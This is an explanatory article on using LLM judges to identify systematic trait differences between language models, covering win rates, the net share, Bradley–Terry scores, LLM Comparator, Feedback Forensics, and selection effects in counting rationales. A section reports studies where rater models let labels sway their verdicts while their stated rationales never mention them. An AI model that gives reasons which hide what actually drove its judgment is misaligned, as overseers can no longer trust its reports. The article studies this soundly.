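# Using automatic raters to identify systematic differences between language models

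## What an automatic rater reports and what a trait claim says

A language model is a program that generates text in reply to a piece of text called the prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. An automatic rater is a language model that compares the responses two other models gave to the same prompt. Researchers also call it an autorater or an LLM (large language model) judge. The two responses form a response pair, and a typical evaluation runs the rater on hundreds or thousands of pairs.

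Companies and researchers use automatic raters mainly to find out which of two models is better. They also use the outputs to describe how the models differ, for example to claim that one is wordier or more formal than the other. These claims are harder to support than they look, because most rater outputs are judgments of quality, and a word like "concise" means little unless you name the other model and the prompts.

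### How raters replaced much human comparison

Before 2023, evaluators who wanted to compare two chatbots on open-ended questions mostly asked people which answer they preferred. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called human evaluation the gold standard but "exceptionally slow and costly", and proposed using a strong language model as the judge instead. Others had already tried this, as had the same group in a blog post, but the paper named the method LLM-as-a-judge and tested it systematically.

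The test used six models' answers to 80 two-part questions. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, judged the pairs as well. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures fell to 66% and 63%, so GPT-4 still agreed with a human voter about as often as a second person did.

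That is good evidence that a rater can stand in for a person's overall preference, but it is not evidence about traits. Zheng and colleagues noted that helpfulness has several dimensions, such as accuracy, relevance and creativity, and that their study combined them into a single measure.

Automatic raters spread quickly, largely because they are cheap. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) drew on conversations with more than 20 people at a large technology company and found that automatic comparison was one of the most common ways of evaluating a new model. Developers ran it first and paid for human ratings later. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described a public website that ranks models by having visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. The site, now called Arena, launched automatic votes on July 30, 2026,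 according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). Arena trained a model on millions of visitors' votes and uses its votes in place of theirs, which produces a ranking in under an hour instead of days. For models released after the training data ended, the correlation between the automatic ranking and the live one exceeded 0.98. But this rater only assigns each response a number, so its ranking can match the visitors' almost exactly without showing a developer how the models differ.

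### Verdict, rationale and trait judgment

Claims about traits rest on three kinds of rater output, and much confusion comes from treating one as if it were another.

The verdict is the rater's overall choice of the better response in a pair, or a tie. Its form varies by system. In the libraries that Kahng and colleagues describe, the rater picks a point on a scale from "A is much better" (1.5) to "B is much better" (−1.5), and evaluators often repeat the comparison several times and average the scores. The commercial rater documented in Google Cloud's *Run AutoSxS pipeline to perform pairwise model-based evaluation* returns only model A, model B, or an error. It cannot return a tie, but it attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to its choice.

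The rationale is the rater's written reason for its verdict. Google Cloud's rater puts it in a column next to the choice, and Zheng and colleagues counted such explanations among the main advantages of using automatic raters.

In a trait judgment, the rater decides which response shows more of a named trait, regardless of which is better. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) presents a toolkit for such judgments. For each pair of responses and each trait, the rater selects response A, response B, both or neither.

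An automatic rater's outputs can favor different responses to the same prompt. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Response A reads, "About ten minutes, then put it in cold water." Response B reads, "Boil it for about ten minutes, or eleven if it comes straight from the fridge. Then put it in cold water for five minutes, which stops the cooking and makes the shell easier to peel." The rater picks B, and its stated rationale is that B allows for a cold egg and explains the cooling step. When asked separately which response is more concise, the same rater picks A.

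B is better, at least for a cook who wants the extra detail, even though A is more concise. An analyst who had only the verdict would not learn about this difference in conciseness. The rationale would not help much either, since it covers the points that decided the choice and leaves out A's brevity. The verdict may also partly reflect verbosity bias, a rater's tendency to prefer longer responses when the extra length adds nothing. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found this bias to be very small in 21 recent raters, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some model families still favour longer answers and one favours shorter ones.

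The same thing happens with real pairs of responses. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 19 raters compared two responses to a request about home workouts. Eight raters preferred one response and eleven the other. All 19 rated response B more specific, and all 18 whose answers on insightfulness stayed the same when the responses swapped places rated response A more insightful. Anyone who used the overall preferences to decide which response was more specific would have got an answer that depended on the choice of rater, even though the raters agreed on specificity.

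Trait judgments are therefore the most direct evidence about traits of the three outputs, but they are still a language model's answers to a question in ordinary words. Their validity, the degree to which they measure what their users think they measure, depends on how closely those answers match what people mean by "concise".

### What a trait claim commits its author to

A trait is a recurring property of a model's responses, relative to a comparison model and a set of prompts. The egg example doesn't establish a trait, because one short answer does not make a model concise. The comparison model and the set of prompts are easier to forget than the need for recurrence.

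Whether a model counts as concise can depend on the model it is compared with and on the prompts. If conciseness is just a matter of length, model A, whose responses average 150 words, is more concise than model B, whose responses to the same prompts average 300. The same responses from A would be wordy compared with those of a model that averages 80. A model may also answer coding questions with bare code and travel questions with long itineraries, so whether it is more concise than another model can depend on the mix of prompts.

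The sentence "A is concise" omits both conditions. To support it, an evaluator would need an outside standard, such as a word limit or a set of responses that readers have accepted as concise. Comparing only A and B cannot provide that standard, since both may be long-winded.

Published definitions are relative in the same way. Findeis and colleagues define a personality trait as any characteristic, other than a capability such as coding skill, that distinguishes a model's responses from other models' responses on a given distribution of prompts. When they tracked the Claude, GPT and Gemini families over about a year, they compared every model with GPT-4o on the same 500 English-language prompts. A high formality score in that study means "more formal than GPT-4o on these prompts". *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) treats a trait as an axis along which two texts can differ,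 such as formal to friendly, and looks for axes on which one model consistently ranks higher than the other.

An evaluator could instead ask the rater to score each response for conciseness on its own, but Findeis and colleagues argue that relative judgments are often easier to make. Picking the friendlier of two responses, for example, is simpler than scoring every response for friendliness on one consistent scale. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise results when the evaluator changed the rater model. However, relative judgments have no zero point.

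### From single pairs to a number

A model's win rate is the share of pairs in which the rater picks its response. Kahng and colleagues found that developers who received a win rate, such as 56%, soon wanted to know the reasons for it, and much of the interest in traits comes from that question.

The figure also depends on the rule for ties. With the graded scale above, A wins a pair if its average score is over 0.3, B wins if the score is below −0.3, and anything between is a tie. To guard against position bias (a rater's tendency to choose a response because of the order in which the two appear), Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two runs disagreed. A tie can mean that the responses are equally good, that they are equally bad, or that the rater gave different answers in the two runs. Chiang and colleagues gave human voters separate buttons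 for "tie" and "both are bad", but most summaries merge the two.

For traits the natural summary is the net share: the share of all pairs in which model A shows more of the trait, minus the share in which model B does. Suppose a rater judges 500 pairs for conciseness. It picks A in 300 pairs and B in 100, and calls the other 100 ties. The net share is

$$\frac{300 - 100}{500} = 0.40.$$

The net share runs from −1, where B shows more of the trait in every pair, to 1, where A does. Ties stay in the denominator, so a trait that seldom comes up cannot have a large net share. Dunlap and colleagues call this quantity the separability score. They score each pair 1, −1 or 0 and take the mean. A pair also gets 0 if the trait does not apply to it, such as coding style when neither response contains code.

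The main measure in *Feedback Forensics* has a different formula but gives the same result when used to compare two models. Findeis and colleagues multiply the share of pairs with a clear choice (here 400 of 500, or 0.8) by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. The rater chooses A in 300 of the 400 clear cases, or 0.75, and chance would give 0.5, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The product is again 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

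The same net share can come from different splits, so it helps to report the three counts along with it. If A is more concise in 300 of 500 pairs, B is more concise in 100, and 100 are ties, the net share is 0.40. B is still more concise in a fifth of the pairs, and a user with certain kinds of prompt might see the reverse of the headline claim. A split of 200 pairs for A, none for B and 300 ties also gives 0.40, but there B is never more concise.

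### The Bradley–Terry model

Win rates and net shares describe two models at a time. With many models, evaluators usually turn pairwise wins into one score per model by means of the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalized it in 1952. Arena's *FAQ* names it as the system behind the site's rankings. It gives each model a score *u* and sets the probability that A beats B to

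$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every model's score doesn't change it. An evaluator therefore has to fix one model's score, for instance at zero, before the others have definite values.

Suppose the verdicts on 500 pairs split as before, with 300 wins for A, 100 for B and 100 ties. Without the ties, A wins 75% of the decided pairs, which corresponds to a score difference of the natural logarithm of 300/100, about 1.10. Suppose also that a third model, C, loses to B in two of every three decided pairs. B's lead over C is then the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. A's lead over C is 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79, so the formula predicts that A will beat C in about 86% of decided pairs, even if nobody has compared them. With real data the differences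 rarely add up exactly, so the evaluator looks for the scores that make the observed results most probable.

The basic formula doesn't account for ties, so the scores depend on how an evaluator handles them. Splitting the 100 ties equally would give A 350 wins out of 500, or 70%, and a lead of 0.85 instead of 1.10. Fang and colleagues list extensions that model ties explicitly.

The prediction about A and C also rests on assumptions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) names two: that the comparisons are sampled without bias, and that rankings are transitive, so a model that beats B also beats any model B beats. Preferences need not be transitive. Fang and colleagues give the example of rock, paper, scissors, where no set of scores can reproduce the results. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, which the Bradley–Terry model describes with 49 free numbers, so some loss of detail is likely.

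A Bradley–Terry score computed from verdicts ranks models by how likely the rater is to prefer their responses. The formula works equally well on trait judgments, so an evaluator who wants to rank models by conciseness should use judgments of which response is more concise.

### Four views of what the outputs show

Researchers disagree about how to get from these outputs to a claim about traits. One view is that a rater's preferences and reasons already reveal traits. Kahng and colleagues suggest that if the reason "is more concise" appears much more often when B wins, a user can hypothesize that B's responses are generally more concise. Findeis and colleagues prefer to ask the rater about each trait directly, without asking which response is better. Dunlap and colleagues argue that a list of traits drawn up in advance may miss the differences that matter, so they have a language model propose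 traits from a sample of pairs and then test the proposals on pairs set aside for that purpose. A fourth view is that verdicts largely reflect the rater. The best support for it comes from Cao and colleagues, whose raters gave matching trait judgments in 85.9% of the comparisons analyzed even when they had picked different winners. This suggests that much of the disagreement between raters' verdicts comes from how much importance each rater gives to differences that both detect.

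## Inferring traits from a rater's preferences and reasons

An evaluation that asks the rater to explain its choices produces hundreds or thousands of short texts about how two models' responses differ, with almost no extra work. If the rater keeps giving the same reason for preferring one model, the obvious explanation is that the model's responses have the quality the rater names. The reasons can reveal differences that nobody thought to ask about, but they tend to omit differences too small to affect the rater's choice. LLM Comparator, a tool that Kahng and colleagues built at Google for exploring rater outputs, is the best evidence that this approach is useful.

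### How LLM Comparator turns reasons into counts

The process starts from the averaged scores on the scale from 1.5 to −1.5. In the journal version of their paper, Kahng and colleagues have the rater judge each prompt six times, flipping the order of the responses in half of the runs. Each rating comes with a rationale, which makes too many to read across hundreds of prompts, so another language model condenses the rationales from the majority side into a few bullet points. If four ratings favor A and two favor B, the bullets summarize only the four rationales for A.

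The tool then sorts the bullets from all the prompts into themes, or rationale clusters. A language model reads a sample of 200 bullets and proposes three to five labels, such as "is more concise". The tool converts every label and bullet into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and assigns a bullet to a label if the similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. Embeddings also reflect phrasing, so "provides more creative text" and "provides more detailed text" can have similar embeddings despite their different meanings. To reduce this effect, the tool paraphrases each bullet three times and averages the embeddings. The language model then reads the bullets that match no label and proposes more labels. This repeats until there are ten labels. A bullet can belong to several clusters or to none.

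For each label, such as "is more concise", the tool counts the prompts on which the rater scored A higher and those on which it scored B higher. Kahng and colleagues write that a notably higher count for B under this label "might suggest" that B is the more concise model.

The tool offers several ways to follow up this tentative suggestion. Users can restrict the counts to one category of prompt, such as coding, and see the win rate there with a 95% confidence interval. They can also look for phrases that one model uses far more often than the other. In one comparison, "Here's an example" appeared 60 times in model A's responses and 5 times in model B's. Finally, users can write small functions that run on every response, such as ones that count words or detect bulleted lists.

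In the first five months, more than 1,000 people at Google used the tool on more than 2,500 evaluations, and over 100 of them opened ten or more. Kahng and colleagues also watched six coworkers, for about 45 minutes each, analyze an evaluation they had recently run. One participant noticed that their own model had answered a coding prompt with bare code, while the baseline added explanations. Filtering for coding prompts turned up more examples, and the cluster "Provide clear explanations" had a much higher count for the baseline. Another participant found a cluster about conciseness in a category with an unusually high win rate, wrote a function to count words, and found irrelevant responses only one or two words long, a real difference that the cluster's label described too favorably.

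In a later survey, 20 of the 24 users who answered the question found the tool helpful for telling two models apart with confidence. But neither the study nor the survey used models whose differences were known in advance, so the results don't show how often users' conclusions were right.

The clustering is also rough. On ten pairs of models, the ten labels covered only 43% of the bullets, and the rest belonged to no cluster. Kahng and colleagues measured how closely the assignments overlapped with those of a slower, more accurate model, on a scale where 1 means identical. Their method scored 0.63, and the better of two conventional clustering methods scored 0.43. A count of 70 mentions therefore contains some error.

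### Why a higher count need not mean a more concise model

Inferring traits from counts can fail even if the clusters are perfect and the rater calls a response concise only when it is the shorter of the two. If conciseness depends only on length, and each model gives the shorter response to 500 of 1,000 prompts, then neither model is more concise than the other.

Suppose first that B is the better model for reasons unrelated to length, and wins 700 pairs to A's 300. Each model has the shorter response in half of its wins, which is 350 wins for B and 150 for A. The rater mentions conciseness in 20% of those, so B gets 70 mentions and A gets 30. B gets more mentions only because it won more often, but a developer looking at the two bars might conclude that B is more concise. Dividing each model's mentions by its wins removes the gap, since 70 out of 700 and 30 out of 300 are both 10%.

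That correction doesn't always work. Suppose A wins 700 pairs, mostly because it is more accurate, and B wins the other 300, mostly on prompts where the two are about equally accurate and B is shorter. A has the shorter response in 440 of its wins, but the rater writes about accuracy in A's wins and mentions conciseness only 35 times. In B's wins there is often little to praise except brevity, and the rater mentions conciseness 120 times. Dividing by wins makes the error worse, because B's lead grows from 120 against 35 to 40% against 5%.

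| Example | Model | Wins | Wins with the shorter response | Mentions of conciseness | Mentions per win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B better for reasons unrelated to length | A | 300 | 150 | 30 | 10% |
| | B | 700 | 350 | 70 | 10% |
| A more accurate, B wins when concise | A | 700 | 440 | 35 | 5% |
| | B | 300 | 240 | 120 | 40% |

The cause is a selection effect: the pairs that produce a mention are not a fair sample of all the pairs. B's brevity gets into the counts only when B wins, and then mostly when brevity helped to decide the matter. B was also shorter on 260 prompts that A won, and none of those can add to B's count. For any model, the share of pairs that yield a mention is a product of three factors:

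$$P(\text{shorter}) \times P(\text{wins} \mid \text{shorter}) \times P(\text{cited} \mid \text{shorter and wins}).$$

In the example where A is more accurate, this comes to 0.50 × 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.12 for B and about 0.50 × 0.88 × 0.08 = 0.035 for A. A claim about conciseness concerns only the first factor, which is 0.50 for both models. The other two depend on how good the responses are in other respects and on what the rater writes about. Raters differ in what they write about because they can detect the same difference but give it different weight, as Cao and colleagues found.

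Breaking the counts down by prompt category may help if A's advantage in accuracy is confined to a few categories, such as history questions, but won't if it varies from prompt to prompt within each category.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) shows how large the effect can be with real raters. It reports 400 direct comparisons between a full answer with source citations and a full answer without them. GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations in 371 comparisons and called 29 ties. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred it in 147. DeepSeek preferred it in 4 and called 395 ties. Although the answers differed in citations every time, a count of how often the rater gave citations as the reason an answer won could reach at most 4 with DeepSeek and 371 with GPT-5.5. The paper distinguishes between perceiving a cue and using it, because a rater may notice the citations and still call a tie.

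Human judgments give a rough idea of how often the losing response is better in some respect. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), people compared 2,205 response pairs in seven languages on overall quality, relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety. In 10.2% of the pairs, they preferred one response on one of the four specific criteria and the other response on another. Summarizing only the reasons for the winner would leave out where the losing response was better. Such splits are probably more common between brevity and detail, which conflict more than, say, truthfulness and safety do.

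Some tools deliberately use only part of a rater's feedback. *CLEAR* (2025) presents one that groups a rater's written feedback on a single model into recurring issues, using only the feedback on responses that fell short of a perfect score. This makes sense for finding faults, but it will make a habit look rarer than it is if the habit also appears in the model's perfect answers.

The problem is easy to fix for conciseness, because counting the words in all 1,000 pairs would show that each model gives the shorter response in 500. Warmth and formality can't be counted like that, so the usual alternative is to ask the rater to judge the trait in every pair, regardless of which response won. Kahng and colleagues tried something similar in an early prototype, which used a language model to test a user's hypothesis on each example. They dropped it because it was slow and its accuracy was inconsistent,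 especially on nuanced questions.

### Treating rationales as statistical data

A more careful way to use reasons is to model how a rater comes to cite them. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) do this for collections of texts such as job applications in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*. In their main method, a language model reads two texts, lists the features on which they differ, and names the stronger text for each feature, but it isn't asked which text is better overall. A second model merges differently phrased features into a common set. For each pair of texts and each feature, the data then show whether the rater cited the feature in favor of the first text, in favor of the second, or not at all.

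The statistical model extends Bradley–Terry, with a separate score for every text on every feature. Let Δ be the first text's score on some feature minus the second's, and let σ be the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts any number into a probability. Then

$$P(\text{cited}) = \sigma\big(f(\Delta) + \gamma\big), \qquad P(\text{first text stronger} \mid \text{cited}) = \sigma(\Delta + \beta).$$

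The function *f* grows with the size of the gap in either direction, so the rater is more likely to mention a large difference than a small one. The term γ represents the rater's tendency to cite that feature regardless of the texts, and β represents position bias. The model also learns from the pairs in which the rater did not cite a feature, since the omission is evidence that the gap was small.

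Arnaudo and colleagues tested the method on 200 synthetic cover letters for a security engineering job, in which they had planted 16 features, such as years of experience and knowledge of Python. The method recovered all 16, while GPT-5.4, given all the letters at once with a high reasoning setting, recovered 13. It also separated the features better, with 16 of its 21 features tracking a single planted one, compared with 13 of 21 for GPT-5.4. The method cost $3.45 to run, and GPT-5.4 cost $0.26.

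The results on real text were less striking. The researchers tested the method on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. The method found 29 features in 300 exchanges, such as concrete illustrations and confrontational tone. A predictor using these features correctly picked which of two replies had persuaded the poster in 62.6% of new pairs. One using an earlier set of more than 3,000 hand-built features was right in 63.8%, and one using only reply length in 59.3%. The readable features did about as well as the opaque ones, but they weren't clearly better than reply length alone, since the 95% intervals of all three overlap.

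An extension of the method deals with the kind of data LLM Comparator collects. The rater first picks a winner and then lists only the qualities that the winner shows more of. The model treats the verdict as given and makes the chance of a citation depend on the gap in the winner's favor:

$$P(\text{cited} \mid \text{verdict}) = \sigma(\pm\Delta + \gamma),$$

with a plus sign if the first item won and a minus sign if the second did.

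This solves the problem of unequal wins. We can apply the formula to the worked examples by giving each model a single conciseness score. In the example where B is better for reasons unrelated to length, the rater cites conciseness in 10% of each model's wins. The formula fits those two rates only if the models' conciseness scores are equal, which is correct.

The formula doesn't solve the problem in the other example, where the rater cites conciseness in 5% of A's wins and 40% of B's. It gives B a lead of about 1.27 in conciseness, although neither model is shorter more often. The formula assumes that, once the verdict is known, the chance of citing a feature depends only on the gap in that feature and the rater's habits. It can't represent a rater that leaves out A's brevity because it is explaining A's accuracy instead.

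The main method does better because it doesn't ask the rater to pick a winner. The rater's list can therefore include qualities of either side, and a quality such as brevity can appear even if it wouldn't have decided a preference. A glaring factual error might still crowd out smaller differences, though the model assumes that it doesn't. These experiments also don't compare two language models across a set of prompts, so how well the method would work for that purpose is an open question.

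The extension provides some evidence that winning reasons carry information. Four raters each compared 2,000 pairs from each of two collections of 100 student essays. The sums of the essays' feature scores correlated with human grades at 0.89 to 0.92 in one collection and 0.77 to 0.86 in the other, but verdicts alone could account for much of that. A better test is whether citations follow the estimated gaps or merely reflect each rater's favorite phrases. A model that included the gaps predicted citations on new pairs with 3% to 23% less squared error than a model based on habit alone, so the reasons track real differences, though sometimes only weakly.

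### Whether the reasons match what drives the verdict

A rationale is faithful if it states what led to the verdict. Researchers usually test this by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as a label attached to a response, and checking whether the verdict changes and whether the rater mentions the label.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether six raters' rationales mentioned a cue that influenced their choices. The raters compared pairs of factual answers and pairs of creative texts. The researchers labeled one response as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. On creative writing, the swap changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose a given response by 71 percentage points, but none of its rationales mentioned the date. For GPT-4o, the change was 16 points on creative writing and 30 on factual answers, and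 again no rationale mentioned the date. On factual answers, Gemma 3 mentioned the date in 46% of its rationales and Qwen3 in 57%, though the label still swayed both. On creative writing, those figures fell to 0% and 5%.

These models are old by now, and labels this blunt are rare in practice. But the pattern also occurs outside rating. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) calls such influences "unverbalized biases" and describes an automated method for finding them, with an example from Claude Sonnet 4's decisions on loan applications. A real difference can therefore determine many of a rater's verdicts without appearing in any cluster of its stated reasons.

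A rater's reasons can also depend on how the responses are labeled. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had raters compare summaries written by language models with summaries from older software that extracts sentences from the source. The raters saw the same texts with no labels, with correct labels, with the labels swapped, or with an official-looking but meaningless badge. In cases where the verdict stayed the same, the explanations still shifted substantially toward whatever the labels suggested. A rater that knows which model wrote which response might therefore give reasons that fit the model's reputation, so evaluators should hide the models' names.

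As a remedy, Tapwal and colleagues had the rater write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, before scoring anything. The rater couldn't edit the notes afterward and had to base its scores on them alone. This made both its verdicts and its explanations markedly less sensitive to labels.

A rationale that fits its verdict well doesn't guarantee that either is right. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve raters and found that they could write reasons consistent with their own verdicts even when people had preferred the other response. Asking for reasons didn't reliably bring the verdicts closer to people's. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that raters can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. Training that rewarded only correct verdicts made the rater's reasons match people's less well. Rewarding matching reasons as well raised the match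 from 25% to 37%, which is still low.

Unfaithful reasons do less harm to claims about traits than to explanations of why a model wins. "B is more concise" can be a true description of two responses even if brevity had no influence on the verdict, and an evaluator who only wants to know about conciseness can use it. Perfect faithfulness would not remove the selection effect, however. In the example where A wins on accuracy, a rater that named only what decided each verdict might have mentioned A's brevity even fewer than 35 times.

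## Asking the rater about one trait at a time

If we only count the reasons a rater gives for its preferences, we miss the brevity of responses that lost. Asking about each trait directly avoids this problem because the rater gives an answer for every pair, whichever response a reader would prefer. Feedback Forensics, a toolkit by Findeis and colleagues, is the most developed version of this approach and includes a list of 40 traits, such as conciseness, politeness and the use of emojis.

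The evaluator now has to choose the traits and trust that the rater applies the words for them as intended. That trust is hard to establish, even for words as plain as "verbose" and "concise".

### From constitutions to single traits

The toolkit grew out of a method for explaining preferences. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier paper by Findeis and others, starts from pairs of responses in which someone has already picked the better one. It looks for a short list of plain-language principles that would let a language model reproduce those picks. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write the principles first and then train a model on them.

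A language model proposes candidate principles from the data, an embedding model groups similar ones, and the method keeps one from each group. A rater then applies each candidate to the pairs, and the method drops the ones that do poorly. The remaining principles form the constitution. Its score is the share of the original picks that a model using it reproduces.

A constitution doesn't specify how to combine its principles into one verdict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Findeis co-wrote, compares two ways of doing this with the same principles. In one, a language model read the whole list and picked a winner. In the other, a model applied each principle separately and the majority decided. The two methods picked the same winner only 73% of the time, when coin flips would match about 50% of the time. If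 "is more accurate" and "is more concise" are both on the list and they conflict, a model that reads the whole list has to choose which matters more, and people can't tell from the list how it does so.

Feedback Forensics avoids this problem by scoring each trait separately and never combining them. It reuses the earlier method's steps for applying principles to pairs. It also identifies which traits a particular model shows, a question that *Inverse Constitutional AI* did not address.

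### Three annotations for each pair

Findeis and colleagues attach up to three kinds of label, or annotation, to every pair of responses. The human annotation records which response a person preferred, if the data include that. The target-model annotation marks the response from the model under study, and software fills it in from the records without a rater. The personality annotation is the rater's trait judgment.

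*Feedback Forensics Annotations*, the project's data release, published by rdnfn, includes a sample record whose prompt asks for a short story about a pet. Model X wrote about a black cat on moonlit rooftops, and Model Y wrote about a golden retriever that finds a lost toy. The human preferred the cat story, which is also the choice listed for two traits, a sense of mystery and a more adventurous setting. If Model X is the target, the target-model annotation also lists the cat story.

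Comparing the rater's judgments of mystery with the target-model annotations over many pairs would show whether Model X writes the more mysterious stories. Comparing the same judgments with the human annotations would show whether people prefer mysterious stories. These are separate findings, since a model can easily show a trait that people don't care for.

The rater receives the two responses and a numbered list of instructions such as "Select the response that is more concise". For each one it answers A, B, Both or None. "Both" is for yes-or-no traits that the two responses share, and "None" is for traits that don't apply to the pair. In all other cases, the prompt tells the rater to choose A or B, even if it is unsure. To save money, one request covers several traits, so the rater answers each question separately but sees the others at the same time. All the new annotations for the September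 2025 version of the paper cost slightly less than $100.

### Relevance, kappa and strength

The toolkit's main score, called strength, is Cohen's kappa multiplied by relevance, the share of pairs in which the rater makes a clear choice. Kappa uses only those pairs:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share in which the rater's choice matches the other annotation and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance.

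Multiplying kappa by relevance stops rare traits from looking important. When Findeis and colleagues compared GPT-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, with GPT-4o on 500 prompts, GPT-oss-20b had a perfect kappa of 1.00 for suggesting illegal activities. But the trait's relevance rounded to zero, which means the kappa came from at most two pairs, so the strength was 0.00.

The usual method estimates chance agreement, $p_e$, from how often each annotation picks A and how often it picks B. This can go badly wrong when one annotation only marks which response came from a particular model. Suppose a data file lists the target model's response first in every pair, and the rater finds that response more formal in 90% of them. The target-model annotation is always A, so the observed agreement is 90%. The expected agreement is also 90%, because a rater that answered A in a random 90% of pairs would match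 just as often. Kappa would therefore be zero, even though the target model's response is nearly always the more formal one.

Findeis and colleagues instead randomize the order in which the rater sees the responses, and set $p_e$ to one half. A rater that always picked the first response would then pick the target model's about half the time, so its kappa would correctly be about zero.

This choice is also what makes strength equal to the net share. Suppose that in *n* pairs the rater finds more of the trait in the target model's response *a* times and in the other model's response *b* times. Relevance is $(a+b)/n$, and $p_o$ is $a/(a+b)$. With $p_e = 1/2$,

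$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{a}{a+b} - \frac{1}{2}}{\frac{1}{2}} = \frac{a-b}{a+b}, \qquad \text{strength} = \frac{a-b}{a+b} \times \frac{a+b}{n} = \frac{a-b}{n}.$$

Readers can therefore count pairs instead of using kappa. The same arithmetic works for human preferences if there are no tied votes. Strength is then the share of pairs in which people preferred the response with more of the trait, minus the share in which they preferred the other response.

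### Six models compared with GPT-4o

In 2025, Findeis and colleagues gave 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena to six models that were recent at the time, and paired each response with GPT-4o's response to the same prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, judged all 40 traits. The table gives the strength for six of those traits. A positive number means the model showed the trait more often than GPT-4o did.

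| Trait | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mistral Medium 3.1 | GPT-oss-20b | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.07 | −0.21 |
| More concise | −0.42 | −0.39 | −0.02 | −0.41 | −0.07 | 0.34 |
| More bold and italics | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.11 | −0.65 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.33 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.61 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| Asks a follow-up question at the end | −0.14 | 0.32 | −0.04 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
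| Compliments the user's question | 0.54 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |

Some of these differences are large and specific, and a ranking by overall quality would not reveal them. Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented the user's question far more often than GPT-4o, and none of the other five models did so to any notable extent. GPT-5 used much less bold and italic text than GPT-4o, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.1 used much more.

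### Why opposite questions give different numbers

The rater did not score "more verbose" and "more concise" as exact opposites. If it had, each model's two scores would have been equal in size with opposite signs. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.70 for verbosity and −0.42 for conciseness, and GPT-5 scored −0.21 and 0.34.

Part of the explanation is relevance. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro comparison, the rater made a clear choice about verbosity in 94% of pairs but about conciseness in only 57%. The kappas were 0.74 for verbosity and −0.74 for conciseness, so when the rater did choose, it favored one side to the same degree on both questions. The scores differ in size only because it chose less often on conciseness.

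That explains only part of the result for GPT-5. Its relevance figures were similar, at 0.96 and 0.55, but its kappas were −0.22 and 0.61. Converting relevance and kappa back into approximate counts shows where the difference comes from.

| Comparison with GPT-4o | Question | Named model | GPT-4o | No clear choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | More verbose | 409 | 61 | 30 |
| | More concise | 37 | 248 | 215 |
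| GPT-5 | More verbose | 187 | 293 | 20 |
| | More concise | 221 | 54 | 225 |

The rater judged GPT-5 more verbose in about 187 pairs, but judged GPT-4o more concise in only 54. So in at least 133 pairs, it judged GPT-5's response more verbose without judging GPT-4o's more concise. When GPT-4o was the more verbose model, the rater seems to have been much more likely to judge GPT-5's response more concise.

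One possible reason is that the rater judges verbosity by length and conciseness by how few words a response wastes. A longer response that covers more could then be more verbose without being less concise. This would explain the counts if GPT-5's longer responses were often dense, but Findeis and colleagues don't test it. The instructions may also contribute. They tell the rater to answer "None" when a trait doesn't apply, but not how large a difference must be for the trait to apply. When one of the researchers labeled pairs by hand, they often found it harder to decide whether a trait applied than which response had more of it.

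The choice of word can change the conclusion. GPT-oss-20b was rated more verbose than GPT-4o, with a score of 0.20, but about equally concise, with a score of −0.02. Scores of equal size and opposite sign also don't prove that the rater treated the words as opposites. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.07 and −0.07, but only because a small kappa with a high relevance happened to give a product of the same size as a larger kappa with a low relevance. It is therefore worth asking both questions and reporting how often the rater declined to choose.

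### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. Around the same time, Chatbot Arena was testing an experimental version, and some users noticed that the two seemed to behave differently. The experimental version is no longer accessible, but the Arena team had published a set of its responses. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version and had the rater compare the two sets of responses.

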